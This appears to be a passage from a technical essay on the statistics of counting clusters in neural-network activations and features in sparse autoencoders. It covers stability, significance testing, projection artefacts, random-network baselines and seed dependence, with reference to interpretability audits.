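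Nellen, Turishcheva and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to cluster neuronal function*, tested the effect of the clustering algorithm's random seed separately from that of the network's. They trained networks to predict the activity of neurons in the mouse visual cortex, which gave each neuron a vector of learned weights, and fitted Gaussian mixtures to these vectors. When they changed only the mixture's seed, agreement between the clusterings fell steeply as the number of clusters grew. Agreement was lower still when they kept the mixture's seed and retrained the network from a different seed.

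An audit of one deployed network does not require the same subconcepts to reappear after retraining, because the network's weights are fixed. It could represent five kinds of violence even if a similarly trained network represents four. Retraining matters if the safety case also covers later versions, or if the measurement relies on another trained network, such as a sparse autoencoder.

Dimension reduction can add another random seed. *One note in three* (2026) groups findings about notes written by AI scribes, after reducing the data with UMAP, a nonlinear method that involves random choices. Three UMAP seeds gave 17, 20 and 21 clusters, with an average ARI of 0.73. Changing three other settings gave counts between 17 and 54. The study reports the instability across seeds along with its count of 17, which is more informative than the count alone.

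### Stable and wrong

The argument for treating a stable count as correct is that an algorithm given the wrong K has to make an arbitrary choice, and will make it differently each time. If K is too small, it must merge groups that belong apart, and if K is too large, it must split a group somewhere. Only the right K avoids such a choice and so gives the same clusters each time.

A cluster count can be repeatable and still be wrong. Suppose three equally common groups lie on a line, centred at 0, 5 and 20, each with a standard deviation of 1. An analyst runs an idealised k-means that always finds the best solution, with K = 2. Merging the groups at 0 and 5 gives an average squared distance to the nearest centre of about 5.2, while merging the groups at 5 and 20 gives 38.5. Almost every sample therefore leads to the first solution, which makes K = 2 stable even though there are three groups.

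If the centres are instead at 0, 10 and 20, merging either neighbouring pair gives a loss of about 17.7. Chance differences in the groups' sizes and positions decide which pair merges, so two samples give different clusterings half the time, however large they are. When that happens, the middle group, a third of the points, switches clusters and the ARI is about 0.1. K = 2 was just as wrong with the earlier centres, but here it is also unstable because two solutions tie.

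Von Luxburg reports a general theorem that, as the sample grows, idealised k-means becomes perfectly stable if its objective has a single best solution and stays unstable if several solutions tie. This holds for every K, right or wrong. Exact ties come from symmetry, and real data are rarely symmetric, so a large enough sample will usually give stable results even when K is wrong, an implication von Luxburg calls "distressing".

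The instability caused by a near-tie also disappears with enough data. If the middle group is at 9.5 instead of 10, clustering merges the more distant pair in about 17% of samples of 50 points, but in almost no samples of 1,000. With more prompts, an auditor would see K = 2 become stable, but it would be no more correct.

Even a single group can produce stable clusters. The best place to split a one-dimensional Gaussian in two is at its mean. Two independent samples of 1,000 points put the cut in slightly different places, so about 2.4% of points change sides, and the average ARI is about 0.91. With 100,000 points it is 0.99. *PASM* (2026), a model of hurricane evacuation decisions, treats an ARI above 0.8 as strong, and two halves of one Gaussian would pass. In several dimensions, a round Gaussian has no single best direction for the cut, but an elongated one does.

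*Study-Strategy Clusters from EdNet Logs Track Engagement, Not Mastery* (2026) found that clusterings of online learners stayed stable under resampling, even for a poorly separated subdivision with a silhouette score of about 0.2. The study accepts clusters based on stability rather than density. That is defensible if the aim is a repeatable way to sort learners, but not if the claim is that separate types of learner exist.

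The theorem extends to other methods that optimise an objective, provided that their solution converges as the sample grows. A mixture whose components have the wrong shape can therefore split one group the same way every time. Gong and colleagues use diagonal covariances, which can split a tilted group into several components. If several of the five components of "violence" are pieces of one such group, the same pieces could reappear in every resample.

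### Why starting points help

In practice, k-means often stops at a solution that is not the best, which makes instability more informative when K is too large. Suppose the data form two well-separated Gaussians on a line and K = 3. If each group contains at least one starting centre, the centres tend to stay in the groups where they began, and the group that started with two gets split. Each group has about a one-half chance of being split, so repeated runs disagree even with unlimited data. With K = 2 and one starting centre in each group, every run finds the same solution.

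The proof covers only this simple case, with a starting rule that spreads the centres across the groups. Von Luxburg expects the result to hold more widely, but not when K is too small, because the centres then leave the groups where they began. In one example, k-means ran with the wrong K, 2, on three Gaussians at three corners of a rectangle. The result was stable when the groups held equal shares of the points, but unstable when one of the two diagonally opposite groups held 60% of them.

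Instability is therefore stronger evidence that K is too large than stability is that K is right. *Why Network Segmentation Projects Fail* (2026) applies this reasoning to survey data, refitting models with three, four and five classes to 200 resampled data sets. With five classes, no resample reached an ARI of 0.8, which ruled out five. Three and four classes were about equally stable, so stability could not decide between them, and a separate likelihood test ruled out three.

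Von Luxburg limits even this use to compact clusters and to small numbers of them, around ten rather than a hundred. Nellen and colleagues added a term to the training loss that pulls the neurons' vectors into clusters, and this roughly doubled the agreement between networks. But agreement did not peak at any number of clusters from 5 to 60, and they concluded that these neurons probably form a continuum. Their conclusion is plausible because the same method reached an ARI of 0.96 on marmoset retinal cells, which have well-established distinct types. However, earlier estimates for the mouse cortex run from 20 to 50 types, a range where theory gives little reason to expect a clear peak.

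Careful fitting also makes stability uninformative. Analysts commonly run k-means from many starting points and keep the best result, which brings it close to an idealised algorithm that always finds the optimum. Mourer, Lebbah and colleagues (2020) point out in *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off* that the results are then trivially stable under resampling once the sample is reasonably large. An auditor who wants to use restarts as evidence has to compare the individual runs before discarding all but the best.

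### Requiring instability within clusters

Mourer and colleagues propose that a good clustering should be stable, and that no cluster in it should have a stable split. For each K, they add random noise to the data, cluster again and measure the ARI with the original clustering. They then split each cluster into smaller ones and apply the same test to each split. The score for K is the ARI for the whole clustering minus the average ARI for the splits, weighted by cluster size.

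With groups at 0, 5 and 20, K = 2 does well on the first part of the score. But the cluster that merges the groups at 0 and 5 holds two thirds of the points and splits cleanly into those two groups, which lowers the score. K = 3 avoids this penalty if splitting a single group is less stable.

Adding noise reveals that contrast, but resampling does not. Suppose the analyst scales the data to a standard deviation of 1 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. For one Gaussian cut at its mean, about 9% of the points change sides and the ARI is 0.66, regardless of sample size. For two equal Gaussians whose means are five within-cluster standard deviations apart, the ARI is about 0.91. The ARI is lower for the single Gaussian because the cut runs through the densest part of the data rather than through a gap.

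The amount of noise partly defines what a cluster is, because enough noise merges any two neighbouring groups. Mourer and colleagues therefore try noise levels from zero up to the point where a single cluster scores best, and take the maximum or mean of the results. This avoids committing to one level, but they still have to choose the range and how to combine the results. The scores 0.66 and 0.91 also differ only in degree, so two moderately separated subconcepts and one oddly shaped group could score alike.

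### Prototypes in image classifiers

Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, applied a stability test to mixtures fitted inside neural networks. Their method, Prototypical Concept-based Explanations, starts from relevance scores, which estimate how much each neuron contributed to a classifier's decision about an image. For each class, such as "flamingo", they fitted a Gaussian mixture to the scores of its training images. The mean of each component is a prototype, meant to represent one typical way the classifier recognises the class.

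Five prototypes were fitted to each of ten subsets of the data and matched across subsets. The average cosine similarity of the matched pairs was 0.92, 0.91 and 0.96 for three classifiers. A single Gaussian could also produce averages this high. This can happen when the scores for a class form one cloud whose mean is far from zero. Each prototype is then the class mean plus an offset. If the offsets are perpendicular to the mean and unrelated between subsets, the cosine similarity of two prototypes is 1/(1 + r²), where r is the length of an offset divided by the length of the mean. This gives 0.91 for r = 0.31 and 0.96 for r = 0.20, even though nothing specific to the individual prototypes repeats across subsets.

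Matching each prototype to its most similar counterpart further raises the measured similarity, as does any overlap between the subsets. Subtracting the class mean before taking cosines would make the test more demanding. Running the same procedure on points drawn from a single Gaussian would show how much similarity to expect without any clusters.

Dreyer and colleagues' comparison shows that high similarity does not guarantee that prototypes distinguish classes well. Prototypes fitted to the neurons' largest activations, instead of relevance scores, were almost perfectly stable, with a similarity of about 0.99 for all three classifiers. But they were much worse than the relevance prototypes at assigning new images to the right one of eight related animal classes, a measure that Dreyer and colleagues call coverage. Coverage was between 28% and 40% for the activation prototypes, compared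 with 56% to 71% for the relevance prototypes and 12.5% for guessing. The activation prototypes had fairly even entries, so they probably all pointed in nearly the same direction.

As Dreyer and colleagues added prototypes, stability fell and coverage rose. Choosing the most stable number would therefore favour very few prototypes, which could hide useful groups. For the class "carton", images of cats in cartons received their own prototype only when the number increased. Rising coverage is not enough to determine the number either, because extra components also help to fit the shape of a single irregular group. Dreyer and colleagues left the automatic choice of the number to future work.

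### Repeating counts in language models and elsewhere

Haket and Daniels tested how much their clusters of word uses in BERT depend on the starting point. For each word, they fixed the data and the number of clusters, fitted the Gaussian mixture from 1,000 random starts, and computed the ARI for all pairs of runs. They also read the conversations to see which uses the clusters contained.

| Word | Clusters | Average ARI | What reading the uses showed |
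|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | 5 | 0.99 | Five uses, matching the clusters |
| Planet | 4 | 0.96 | Six uses |
| Marriage | 9 | 0.61 | Two distinct clusters and seven that blend together |

The results for "planet" and "marriage" fit the theory. The four clusters for "planet" were highly repeatable, although a reader found six uses. The nine for "marriage" were unstable, and a reader could tell few of them apart. For "duty", the ARI fell to 0.79 when Haket and Daniels kept only two dimensions, so repeatability also depends on how many dimensions are kept. The readings are judgements, and another reader might divide the uses of "planet" differently. All 1,000 runs used the same conversations, so the test doesn't show whether a different set would give the same clusters.

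*Clozing the Gap* (2026) clustered the vocabulary of GPT-2, an early language model, in five k-means runs for each number of clusters, K. Agreement between runs fell as K grew but stayed far above zero, the value for random labels. Beating random labels is weak evidence that the clusters are real, because agreement reaches 0.91 even when a single Gaussian is split into halves.

These tests fix K and check whether the same points stay together. To measure uncertainty in the count, the analyst has to let it vary between runs. *PASM* reports an average ARI of 0.88 across 20 UMAP seeds and concludes that its subpopulations reflect stable structures in the data, but the number of clusters ranged from 6 to 11. The ARI can stay high despite this variation because small clusters can appear or disappear without affecting many pairs of points.

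*Heterogeneous Ordinal Structure Learning with Bayesian Nonparametric Complexity Discovery* (2026) found five types among 4,788 survey respondents and refitted the model to 20 resampled data sets. The refits used four clusters on average. The study attributes this to the two smallest types occasionally merging, but five was the maximum, so an average of four means that the typical refit lost a type. Each refit assigned respondents to their clusters with an average probability of 0.97, yet only 73% of respondents, on average, kept the type they had in the full sample. High assignment probabilities within one fit therefore don't show that another sample would give the same clusters.

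An auditor could repeat the whole analysis of "violence", including PCA and the choice of K by BIC, and report how often each K is selected. Fresh prompts are better for this than resampled ones, because sampling with replacement duplicates points, which can lead the model to fit extra components to the duplicates, and smaller subsamples tend to lower the K that BIC selects. The fresh prompts should also use new templates and phrases, since clusters may recur only because every sample contains the same few templates.

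## Testing for more than one cluster

K-means and EM return K groups whether or not the data contain any. Tibshirani and Walther (2005) note that the dispersion within clusters tends to fall as clusters are added, and that analysts traditionally look for an "elbow" where the decrease slows. But the decrease also slows when the data contain only one group. For a single one-dimensional Gaussian, the best two clusters leave 36% of the original dispersion, the best three leave 19%, and the best four leave 12%.

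Instead of looking for an elbow, an analyst can use a significance test, which compares a statistic from the data with the values expected under a null hypothesis, here that the data form one cluster. The p-value is the probability, under the null, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. "One cluster" does not specify a distribution, so every test has to use a more definite null, such as a uniform distribution over a box, a density with one peak or a single Gaussian.

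### What each test takes one cluster to be

Several tests use the cluster index. It divides the data in two with k-means and takes the sum of squared distances to the two centres as a fraction of the sum of squared distances to the overall mean. Low values suggest two clusters. For unlimited data on a line, the index depends only on the shape of the distribution:

| Distribution | Cluster index |
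|---|---|
| One Laplace group | 0.50 |
| One Gaussian | 0.36 |
| Two equal Gaussians, means 2σ apart | 0.32 |
| Two equal Gaussians, means 3σ apart | 0.25 |
| One uniform group | 0.25 |
| Two equal Gaussians, means 4σ apart | 0.19 |

A single flat group and two Gaussians 3σ apart have almost the same index, so the test result depends on what kind of single group the analyst uses for comparison.

*Estimating the number of clusters in a data set* (Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie, 2001) defines the gap statistic, which compares the dispersion within k clusters with the dispersion that the same algorithm achieves on reference data drawn from a uniform distribution, which has no clusters. The gap for k is the average log dispersion in the reference data minus the log dispersion in the real data. The rule selects the smallest k whose gap is at least the gap for k + 1 minus an allowance for simulation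 error. On a line, two equal Gaussians therefore need means about 3σ apart before the rule selects more than one cluster, however large the sample.

In several dimensions, the gap statistic can also find too many clusters. *The Gap Statistic*, the notes to one implementation, describes two ways to generate the reference data, one of which draws each feature uniformly and independently. A single Gaussian that has two features with equal variance and a correlation of 0.5 has a cluster index of 0.52, compared with 0.63 for its square reference, so the rule reports at least two clusters. Any correlation above about 0.18 has this effect in a large sample. Aligning the reference box with the principal components avoids the problem.

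SigClust, a test from 2008, uses a single Gaussian as its null. Chakravarti, Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2019), in *Gaussian Mixture Clustering Using Relative Tests of Fit*, describe it as a parametric bootstrap, which means that the analyst simulates the null from a fitted model:

1. Fit one Gaussian to the data.
2. Draw many data sets of the same size from it, for example 1,000.
3. Divide each one in two with k-means and compute its cluster index.
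4. Take as the p-value the share of simulated indices that are lower than the real one.

A low SigClust p-value is evidence against a single Gaussian, but a single cluster need not be Gaussian. *Significance Analysis of High-Dimensional, Low-Sample Size Partially Labeled Data* (2015) points out that uniform, Cauchy or t-distributed data may not count as one cluster when a cluster is defined as a single Gaussian. However, SigClust rejects only for low values of the cluster index, so with enough data it splits a uniform group but leaves a Laplace group whole, whereas BIC adds components to the Laplace group.

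Helgeson and Bair (2016), in *Non-Parametric Cluster Significance Testing with Reference to a Unimodal Null Distribution*, measured how often a test with the wrong null distribution reports false clusters. They generated 100 samples of 1,000 points spread over the surface of a five-dimensional sphere, which has no clusters. SigClust reported clusters in 41 samples with one estimate of the covariance and in 83 with another. It can also report false clusters in Gaussian data, where its null is correct, if many features are correlated. When 40 of 100 features were correlated and each sample had 200 points, three ways of estimating the covariance gave 0, 30 and 89 false findings in 100 samples. Activations also have many correlated dimensions, so an auditor should report how the covariance was estimated along with the p-value.

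SigClust can also miss real groups. Chakravarti and colleagues proved this for a slightly simplified version of the test, with two equal Gaussians that differ along one axis. If some other axis varies enough, k-means splits the data along that axis instead, and the test misses the groups. By their formula, the test can miss groups 4σ apart at any sample size if another axis has a standard deviation above about 4.2σ. In activations, such an axis could reflect prompt length. *Powerful Significance Testing for Unbalanced Clusters* (2023) describes another case, in which SigClust cannot confirm a split between a few outliers and the rest of the data, which is how a rare subconcept could appear.

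The dip test assumes only that the density has one peak. *The Dip Test of Unimodality* (Hartigan and Hartigan, 1985) defines the dip as the largest vertical distance between the data's cumulative distribution and that of the closest single-peaked distribution. It calibrates the test on uniform data, the hardest single-peaked case in large samples, and according to R Documentation, *dip.test* computes its p-values the same way. Skewed or heavy-tailed groups pass as one cluster, and so do two equal Gaussians less than 2σ apart. The test works only in one dimension, so an analyst must first reduce each activation to a single number.

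Helgeson and Bair extend the idea to many dimensions. They smooth each feature until its density has one peak, simulate data from the result, restore the correlations between features and compare the cluster indices of the real and simulated data. On the sphere, their test found clusters in 7 of 100 samples, close to the five expected by chance. It found clusters in 12 of 50 samples in a harder example that also had none, with 50 uniform and 25 Gaussian features.

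Chakravarti and colleagues propose comparing models without assuming that either is true. They fit one Gaussian and a mixture of two to half of the data, then test whether the mixture gives the other half a higher average log-likelihood. Because the second half isn't used for fitting, the test avoids the problem that ordinary likelihood theory fails when a mixture has more components than it needs. But the mixture can fit better even when there is only one group. With enough data, this test too rejects the single Gaussian when the data come from one Laplace distribution.

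An auditor could apply the parametric bootstrap to the five components of "violence" by simulating 1,000 points from one Gaussian and choosing K by BIC again. This would be a weak test. After PCA, a single Gaussian is already aligned with the axes, so BIC would select one component almost every time, and finding five in the real prompts would show only that they are not Gaussian. Simulating from the best four-component fit would test the fifth component more directly, but would still assume Gaussian groups.

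### Testing clusters on the data that made them

A common shortcut is to cluster the data and then test whether the clusters have different means. This gives a significant result almost regardless of the data. Suppose an analyst draws 100 points from one standard normal distribution and splits them at the median. The means of the two halves differ by about 1.6, and each half has a standard deviation of about 0.6. The t statistic, the difference divided by its standard error, is

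1.6 / (0.6 × √(1/50 + 1/50)) ≈ 13,

which corresponds to a p-value below 10⁻²⁰. With 1,000 points the statistic is about 42. The ordinary test assumes that the analyst chose the groups without looking at the values, but here the values determined the groups.

Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) demonstrated the error on real cells in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*. They used agglomerative clustering to divide 600 memory T cells, a single type as far as anyone knows, into three clusters. The ordinary test gave a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for every pair of clusters.

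Their remedy is selective inference, which calculates how often the cluster means would lie at least this far apart if the true means were equal, counting only data sets that would have produced these same two clusters. They keep everything else about the data fixed, move the two clusters together or apart along the line between their means, and find the distances at which the algorithm would still return the same clusters. In one example, the observed distance was 4, and the algorithm returned the same clusters at any distance from 2.8 upwards. The p-value is then the probability of a distance above 4 given that it is above 2.8.

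In the median example, the two halves touch. Pushing them together even slightly would change the clusters, so the observed distance is close to the smallest possible for those clusters and gives little evidence of a difference. For the T cells, the selective p-values were 0.20, 0.27 and 0.70. When Gao and colleagues mixed 200 cells from each of three known types, the selective p-values were all below 10⁻²⁷, so the correction does not remove every finding.

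The selective test loses some power. In data on penguins, it correctly found no difference between two clusters of the same species (p = 0.59), but it also missed three differences between clusters of different species that looked clear in a plot. *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (Chen and Witten, 2022) extends the method to k-means by conditioning on the assignments at every step of the algorithm. Later papers cover tests on a single feature (*Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering*, 2023) and on multiple pairs of clusters (*Selective inference for multiple pairs of clusters after K-means clustering*, 2024).

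The method also requires knowing how much points vary within a group. Gao and colleagues model each point as its own true mean plus Gaussian noise of known covariance, and they estimated that covariance for the T cells from 9,303 other memory T cells. An auditor has no comparable set of prompts known to express one kind of violence. If the assumed noise is too small, ordinary variation within one group looks like a difference in means. Even correctly rejecting the null hypothesis shows only that two clusters have different average means, which is also true of the two ends of a continuum.

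Gao and colleagues and Chen and Witten both show that splitting the sample, though simpler, does not solve the problem. Even if the analyst clusters half the data, assigns the other half to those clusters and tests only the second half, the positions of the test points still decide which cluster they join. If 50 new points from the same normal distribution are divided at the old median, the means of the two halves again differ by about 1.6, with a t statistic above 9.

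Splitting works when the test on the second half needs no cluster labels. Chakravarti and colleagues' test meets this condition because it only compares two densities fixed before the test began. An auditor could also choose a direction using half the prompts, project the other half onto it and apply the dip test. That test would be valid for the projection, although two peaks in a projection do not always mean two groups.

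### Clusters that a projection creates

Points spaced evenly around a ring form one connected group, but projecting them onto any line in the ring's plane gives a distribution with two peaks, one near each end. The ring runs almost at right angles to the line there, so many points land close together. With enough data, the dip test would detect these peaks, and sampling the ring more finely would not remove them.

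In high dimensions, an analyst who chooses the projection after seeing the data can produce almost any clusters. If 1,000 activations with 4,096 entries each are in general position, then however they are split into two groups, some direction projects one group to exactly 0 and the other to exactly 1. A projection that separates "violence" into two clean groups is therefore no evidence that the groups exist unless it also separates new prompts.

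Nonlinear methods such as UMAP can make clusters look more separate than they are in the original data. UMAP is designed to keep neighbouring points close together in a low-dimensional picture, but not to preserve the distances between groups. In *Structural Pattern Mining in Inka Khipus*, Contreras (2026) audited clusters of khipus, the knotted cords on which the Inka kept records. The data described 619 khipus by 27 features. After UMAP reduced these to two dimensions, an algorithm that looks for dense regions found three clusters with a silhouette score of 0.817. The same clusters scored 0.062 in the original 27 dimensions.

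A low score in many dimensions does not rule out clusters, because features that do not separate the groups add to every distance. Two round Gaussian groups 4σ apart in 27 dimensions would score only about 0.12. Comparison with a permutation null is more informative. Contreras shuffled each feature independently, which keeps each feature's distribution but destroys the relations between features, and reran the whole procedure 1,000 times. In 27 dimensions, the shuffled data scored 0.259 on average, well above the real data. In the UMAP picture, about 16% of the shuffled data sets scored at least as high as the real data's 0.817.

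A Gaussian null gave a different result on the same data, with a p-value of 0.036 in the original space. Contreras attributes the difference to skewed features with many zeros, which no Gaussian reproduces. The clusters followed how completely people had recorded each cord's twist direction. Measures of missing documentation predicted a khipu's cluster with 91% accuracy, compared with 72% for always guessing the largest cluster. The first version of the study described the clusters as types of khipu, but the second withdrew that interpretation.

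A test against the permutation null can also miss real groups. If two groups differ in only one feature, shuffling leaves that feature's two peaks intact, so the shuffled data cluster just as well as the real data. After PCA, the test would miss two subconcepts that differ only along the first component. Contreras's result is therefore stronger evidence against joint structure in the khipus than against groups in general.

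UMAP plots of activations need the same checks. Differences in template, prompt length or repeated phrases could separate the prompts, much as missing records separated the khipus. An auditor should measure the separation in the space the claim is about, and run null data through every step of the procedure, including UMAP.

### How far apart groups must be

Failing to find clusters is informative only if the method would probably have found them had they existed. In *Statistical power for cluster analysis*, Dalmaijer, Nord and Astle (2020) simulated Gaussian groups at different separations and counted the data as clustered when the silhouette score reached 0.5. The table gives the share of 100 simulations in which k-means met this threshold, for two features and 160 points in total.

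| Distance between centres | Two equal groups | Groups of 10% and 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 0% | 0% |
| 3σ | 22% | 3% |
| 4σ | 100% | 59% |
| 5σ | 100% | 100% |

Methods that let each point belong partly to several clusters did better. Fuzzy c-means, which adapts k-means in this way, detected two equal-sized groups 3σ apart in 98% of simulations with 160 points. Gaussian mixtures performed similarly in a separate comparison. Dalmaijer and colleagues recommend using 20 to 30 points per expected group and clustering only when the groups are likely to be far apart.

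Beyond that sample size, more data did not help much and sometimes hurt. For two equal groups 3σ apart, the power of k-means fell from 58% with 10 points to 22% with 160. The silhouette score approaches a fixed value as the sample grows, and if that value is below the 0.5 threshold, the score becomes less likely to cross it. This limit comes from the silhouette rule and does not apply to BIC.

Two subconcepts can be well separated without differing much in any single feature of the activation. A difference of half a standard deviation in each of 64 independent features puts their centres 4σ apart. In the simulations, UMAP generally shrank separations below 3σ and stretched those above 4σ, which makes well-separated groups easier to find but can hide closer ones.

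Dalmaijer and colleagues found no false positives when they simulated a single group, but that group was a round Gaussian. A very elongated Gaussian behaves like a Gaussian on a line, and its two halves would pass the threshold, falsely suggesting two clusters. An auditor would need to repeat the simulation with groups shaped like the activations before relying on the power or the false positive rate.

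### Comparing with a random network

The tests so far check whether the points form more than one group, but not whether the network's training played any part in that grouping. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analyses found regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for testing thousands of regions at once.

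The paper argues that interpretability has similar problems. It cites work in which saliency maps (pictures of the inputs that matter most to a decision), probes, sparse autoencoders and searches for circuits all gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It recommends that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, report its uncertainty and test it against explicit alternatives. If several explanations fit equally well, researchers should report them all. For a cluster count, that would often mean reporting a range.

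Its own experiments concern probes. One used linear probes to classify film reviews as positive or negative from BERT's activations. Probes on every layer of the trained network did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of the network with random weights. Another used probes to identify parts of speech, and only those on the middle layers did better than probes on the random copies.

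The same comparison could be made for a count of subconcepts. The auditor would fix the prompts, layer, covariance assumption and candidate values of K, run the analysis on the trained network, and repeat it on B copies with new random weights. For a statistic T that is larger when clusters are clearer, such as the silhouette score, the p-value is

(1 + number of random copies with T at least as large as the trained network's) / (B + 1).

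Twenty random copies of the text encoder are enough to reach a p-value just below 0.05. K is a poor choice for T because a higher count doesn't mean the clusters are clearer, but the auditor should still report the distribution of K across the copies. If they also tend to give five components for "violence", the prompts alone may explain the number.

Gong and colleagues' rule for keeping principal components could give a different number of dimensions for a random network, which could change K even if the groups were equally clear. The auditor should therefore also compare the networks at the same number of dimensions. The paper lists randomly rotating the activations as another possible null, but this would be useless here because PCA undoes the rotation, so K would stay the same.

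The main objection is that random networks preserve real structure in their inputs. Prompts that share the words "with a knife" start from the same token vectors for those words and are likely to stay close after passing through random layers. The paper acknowledges that much of the information about parts of speech is already in the token vectors, and it found the same for the locations of places. In the small language model Pythia-160m, a probe on the token vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in coordinates, and a probe on the output of layers with random weights explained about 38%. Probes on the trained network's last layers explained clearly more than that.

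A match with random networks therefore shows only that training is not needed to explain the clusters; the trained network may still have subconcepts. Other baselines can help identify where the clusters come from. Keeping the trained token vectors and randomising only the later layers tests what those layers add. Running harmless prompts built from the same templates through the trained network tests how much of the count comes from the templates.

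How much the objection matters depends on the claim. Someone building a filter may need to cover every cluster, including those that come from the wording. Someone claiming that the network has learned to distinguish five kinds of violence must show that its results differ from those of the random copies. Even a clear difference could come from training that bends one group into a curve.

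## Counting features in sparse autoencoders

The counts so far come from sorting activations into groups. Many interpretability researchers instead train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a network's activations and count the SAE's features that concern a given concept. A claim such as "the model has seven deception features" would be based on this kind of count.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE rebuilds each activation from a few learned directions. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the usual form. An encoder turns the activation x into a code f, which has one non-negative entry per feature, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from the code:

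f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Training adjusts the matrices W and the vectors b. The function σ sets most entries of the code to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the columns together form the dictionary. Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f),

where the first part is the reconstruction error and S penalises codes with many or large entries. In a ReLU SAE, σ replaces negative values with zero, and S is the sum of the entries. A TopK SAE keeps only a fixed number of the largest entries and needs no penalty.

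The dictionary size corresponds to K in a mixture model, and the researcher sets it before training. If exactly one feature could be active at a time, always with the value 1, minimising the reconstruction error would be the same as k-means, with one centre per feature. In practice dozens of features are active at once, so a single activation can belong to many of them. As with k-means, the error keeps falling as the researcher adds features. Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on GPT-2, and the error fell from 2.72 with 768 features to 1.14 with 98,304, with no clear elbow to suggest a size.

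### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting occurs when a larger dictionary has several narrow features where a smaller one has a single broad feature. Leask and colleagues cite a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, that split into three in a larger dictionary: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII text.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) counts splits by training a probe on one feature, then on two, and so on. Another feature is counted whenever the probe's F1 score, which reflects both misses and false alarms, rises by more than 0.03. By this rule, one SAE had two features for "starts with L", one for capitals and one for lower case. Genuine splits raised the score by 0.05 to 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 would have given one feature instead of two.

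Absorption is harder to notice. In an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, one feature fired on most tokens that begin with S, but not on "short". A feature for the word "short" fired instead, and its direction included a small part of the "starts with S" direction. When Chanin and colleagues removed that part, the "short" feature no longer had a significant effect on the model's ability to name the first letter.

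The sparsity penalty explains this. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" correspond to perpendicular directions of length 1. If the SAE rebuilds "short" from two separate features, it needs two entries of 1, for a penalty of 2. A single feature that points halfway between the two directions rebuilds it equally well with one entry of √2, or about 1.41. The general "starts with S" feature must then stay inactive on "short", because otherwise the SAE would add its direction twice. Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the loss whenever one concept occurs only together with another, and they found it in every language-model SAE they tested. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. An auditor who monitors a single "deception" feature could therefore miss the cases that have narrower features of their own.

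Leask and colleagues asked whether features are basic units, meaning that the set of features is complete and none of them breaks down further. They inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the smaller dictionary had lacked that information. Of 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart in a dictionary half the size, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete.

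Larger dictionaries have the opposite problem, because they can give combinations of concepts their own features. Six features can describe three colours and three shapes, with two active for a blue square. Nine features, one for each combination, can describe the same objects with only one active at a time. Training favours the nine because their codes are sparser, although they add no information. To find such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 feature directions of a first one. It broke a feature for Einstein into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time. The breakdown is incomplete, however, as the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. Leask and colleagues call the choice of dictionary size subjective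 and are unsure whether basic units exist.

### Two seeds, two dictionaries

Even at a fixed size, the dictionary depends on the random initial weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations, changing only the seed. Features have no natural order, so they matched features between the two SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7.

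Two dictionaries of 32,768 features for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, compared with 30% for two dictionaries of 131,000 features for the larger Llama 3 8B. Overlap fell as the dictionary grew and rose with longer training. TopK SAEs were less stable than ReLU SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M with different seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

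Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well where it would fire. Its assigned partner in the other run had a similarity of 0.10 and fired on single characters inside longer words.

A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so roughly half of one direction's squared length is perpendicular to the other. That cosine is still far above chance, since the best match for a random direction among 32,768 other random directions in the 768 dimensions of Pythia-160M has a cosine of about 0.15. Paulo and Belrose also found that the similarities formed two peaks, one of close matches and one of poor ones, which makes a threshold between them less arbitrary.

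The definition of a shared feature can still change the result greatly. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million activations from Gemma 2 2B. For one type of SAE trained on 5 million activations, the encoder and decoder matchings agreed on a partner for 67% of features, but only 2% also passed the 0.7 threshold. With 50 million, the figures were 83% and 29%. The stricter figure is more informative because partners with middling similarity could have unrelated meanings. In one such pair, one feature concerned medical topics and the other mathematical expressions and code. The SAEs trained on small samples reconstructed activations nearly as well as the full SAE, so similar reconstruction does not show that two SAEs have the same features.

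Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. They report an average cosine similarity of 0.80 between matched features for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, using the settings that gave the highest agreement. This can't be compared directly with the 42% figure for shared features. They also found TopK SAEs more consistent than ReLU ones, the reverse of Paulo and Belrose's ranking. Their ReLU SAEs had many rarely active features, which lowered the average, so the ranking seems to depend on the settings and the measure.

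In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs, the rarest group of features, active at most 2.4 times per million tokens, had an average similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent group. This matters particularly for audits, because features for a rare dangerous behaviour may be among the least reproducible.

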